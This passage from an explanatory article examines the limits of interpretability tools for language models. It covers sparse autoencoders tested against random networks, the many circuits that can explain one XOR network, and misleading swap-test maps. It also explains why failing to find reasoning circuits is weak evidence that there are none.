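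An autoencoder can therefore miss reasoning that is present in the activations. Ma and colleagues accept that the reasoning may be spread over many features. A model also doesn't need a feature for reasoning to be able to reason. Barez and colleagues point out that features describe activations in isolation, while explaining behaviour requires knowing how the components interact. A feature for numbers ending in 6 also responds to a surface property, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such features to add.

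### Structure in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A probe could still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

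Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a word like "awful" still leaves a trace that a probe can learn to find, even though the network itself has learned nothing.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens the feature responded to. For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well on the random copies as on the trained network. They were close to useless only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

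The features still differed in a way that this score did not capture. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few. A readable description of a feature therefore isn't evidence of learned computation, but a better measure can distinguish trained networks from random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. However, every version could still learn some of its weights from real activations, and in one version each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

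The team's other experiment is more damaging because they knew which directions the autoencoders should recover. They built artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

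Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. It is therefore safer to treat such features as one useful way of dividing up the activations than as the model's own parts.

The remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised networks too. If training made no difference, the trained network would outscore all of B randomised copies with probability 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies bring this below 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar and recommends further comparisons with shuffled labels or partly trained networks, which can show what training added and when.

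None of this explains away the "Sacramento" result. A network with random weights hasn't learned any capitals. And the swap acted on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so its effect on the answer doesn't depend on the features being the only correct way to divide up the activations.

### Many explanations of one behaviour

More than one circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, making more than 45,000 explanations in total.

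One source of ambiguity is that researchers have to decide what a neuron's activation means. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is the number of inputs that are 1. The neuron detects that at least one input is 1 if a researcher counts any activation above 0 as "on", but that both are 1 if only an activation of 2 counts. XOR can also be computed in different ways, for example as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

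Méloux and colleagues used swap tests to check two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network, with perfect results for both, so the tests didn't settle which explanation was right. The median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. It fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. A language model is far larger and learns far more tasks, so these results don't show which effect would be stronger there, and the researchers leave the question open.

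*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a 2025 study of transformers in which a standard method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. The method may be at fault, or the model may use different parts for different wordings.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the claim. To refute the surface-cue reading, researchers only have to show that every explanation that fits the evidence includes structured intermediate results, even if they can't identify a single algorithm. They can't show this with the XOR network, because it has only four possible inputs and a table of four stored answers would fit as well. A network that tracks five objects through 100 shuffles is a better subject, since no table could hold all the sequences. The ambiguity is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know exactly how the network works.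 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit instead of picking one.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Many researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They run the network on two inputs, swap the part of the activations that they think holds an intermediate value, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. To find that part, they train a map that rearranges the activations until the swaps succeed as often as possible.

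Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this procedure can match almost any algorithm to any network if the map can take any form. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, that some activation can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output itself, and choose activations that the network only has to convert into that output.

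The last assumption mattered little in practice. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The test sentences weren't used to train the maps, so the maps hadn't simply memorised their examples.

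An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't carry out a computation of their own. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had been trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that, at the time, nobody knew of a value that a pretrained language model used but encoded non-linearly. That makes the restriction reasonable, though a network could still store some values non-linearly.

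Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a rule that no English speaker follows, in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". They then found a linear map for Pythia-1b through which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one number in the activations is −2 after "man" and 2 after "woman", and that the model doesn't use it to choose a verb. A second number makes the verb plural when it is above zero, and it is −1 for both words because both are singular. The activations are then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". If the map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the feature, swapping in its value from the "woman" run adds (2, 2) to the "man" run:

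(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The second number is now above zero, so the model writes "are". The swap has connected a number that only reflects gender to one that controls the verb, a connection the model never makes on its own.

The same thing can happen with a rule a researcher might believe. In school addition, 27 + 64 requires carrying a one, and leaving out the carry gives 81 instead of 91. Sutter and Yao's team found a linear map that let them switch a "carry" on and off in this way in Llama-3.1-8B. But when they deleted the two directions involved, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random directions had no clear effect either.

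By contrast, disabling the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in the same model made it fail at most sums. A removal test can therefore expose a false feature that passes a swap test, but it can also make a real feature look false if the model has a second route to the answer.

The invented verb rule also works as a control task, a task on which a sound method should fail. Earlier researchers used such tasks to check whether a probe's answers came from information in the network or from the probe's own training. If a map succeeds as well on an invented rule as on the proposed one, its success is weak evidence about the network. The Dallas swap avoids part of this problem because Lindsey and colleagues chose only the strength of the intervention and didn't train a map to make the model output "Sacramento".

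### Finding structure and failing to find it

A single verified circuit refutes the claim that a model only matches surface patterns, but it doesn't show how often the model uses such circuits. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe their cases as existence proofs. A single verified shortcut likewise refutes the claim that a model always reasons, and the Dallas graph also contained a shortcut.

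Their success rate of about a quarter can't be used to estimate how often the model reasons. Suppose the graphs explain 25% of prompts and show an intermediate step in 15% of all prompts. The true share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the unexplained prompts involve such a step, to 90%, if all of them do. The researchers also chose the prompts, so even the 15% might not apply to ordinary use.

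Failing to find a circuit is weak evidence that there isn't one. Let p be the share of answers that come from structured circuits, and d the share of those circuits that a tool can detect. The chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers is

(1 − pd)ⁿ

If p is 10% and d is 25%, a researcher who examines 20 answers has about a 60% chance of finding nothing. The researcher would need to examine about 120 answers to bring that chance below 5%. Nobody knows d for language models, but researchers can estimate it by testing their tools on networks whose structure they already know. Korznikov and colleagues ran this kind of test for features, using artificial activations, and most of the autoencoders missed more than 90% of the features.

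A failure to find a structure in a network is more convincing when the same tool has found that kind of structure elsewhere. Lin and colleagues showed that one small network carried intermediate results from step to step, while another with the same design made errors that fitted a particular shortcut. The shortcut explains the second network's errors, so the conclusion that the network used it doesn't rest only on a failure to find a better method.

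### From small open models to the strongest ones

Most of the networks in these studies are much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The largest network Ma and colleagues studied had 12 billion parameters, and the largest Heap and colleagues studied had 6.9 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but a lightweight one from October 2024.

A small transformer's abilities are good evidence of what the architecture allows. If a 12-layer network can chain sums within a forward pass, nothing about transformers prevents a larger one from doing the same. The method a small model uses is much weaker evidence of how other models work, because networks that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms for tracking shuffled objects. If a small model lacks an ability, that is very weak evidence that models which solve problems it can't also lack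 it.

Doubts about the tools carry over more readily from small models to large ones, and some may grow with scale. Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. Results from small models therefore don't show that the same method works on a model many times larger, and each comparison with a random network has to be repeated on the larger model.

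An attribution graph explains a model's choice of one token, which is enough when the answer is a single token such as "Austin". The strongest models are reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Tracing one of those answers would take thousands of graphs and an account of how the written steps connect them.
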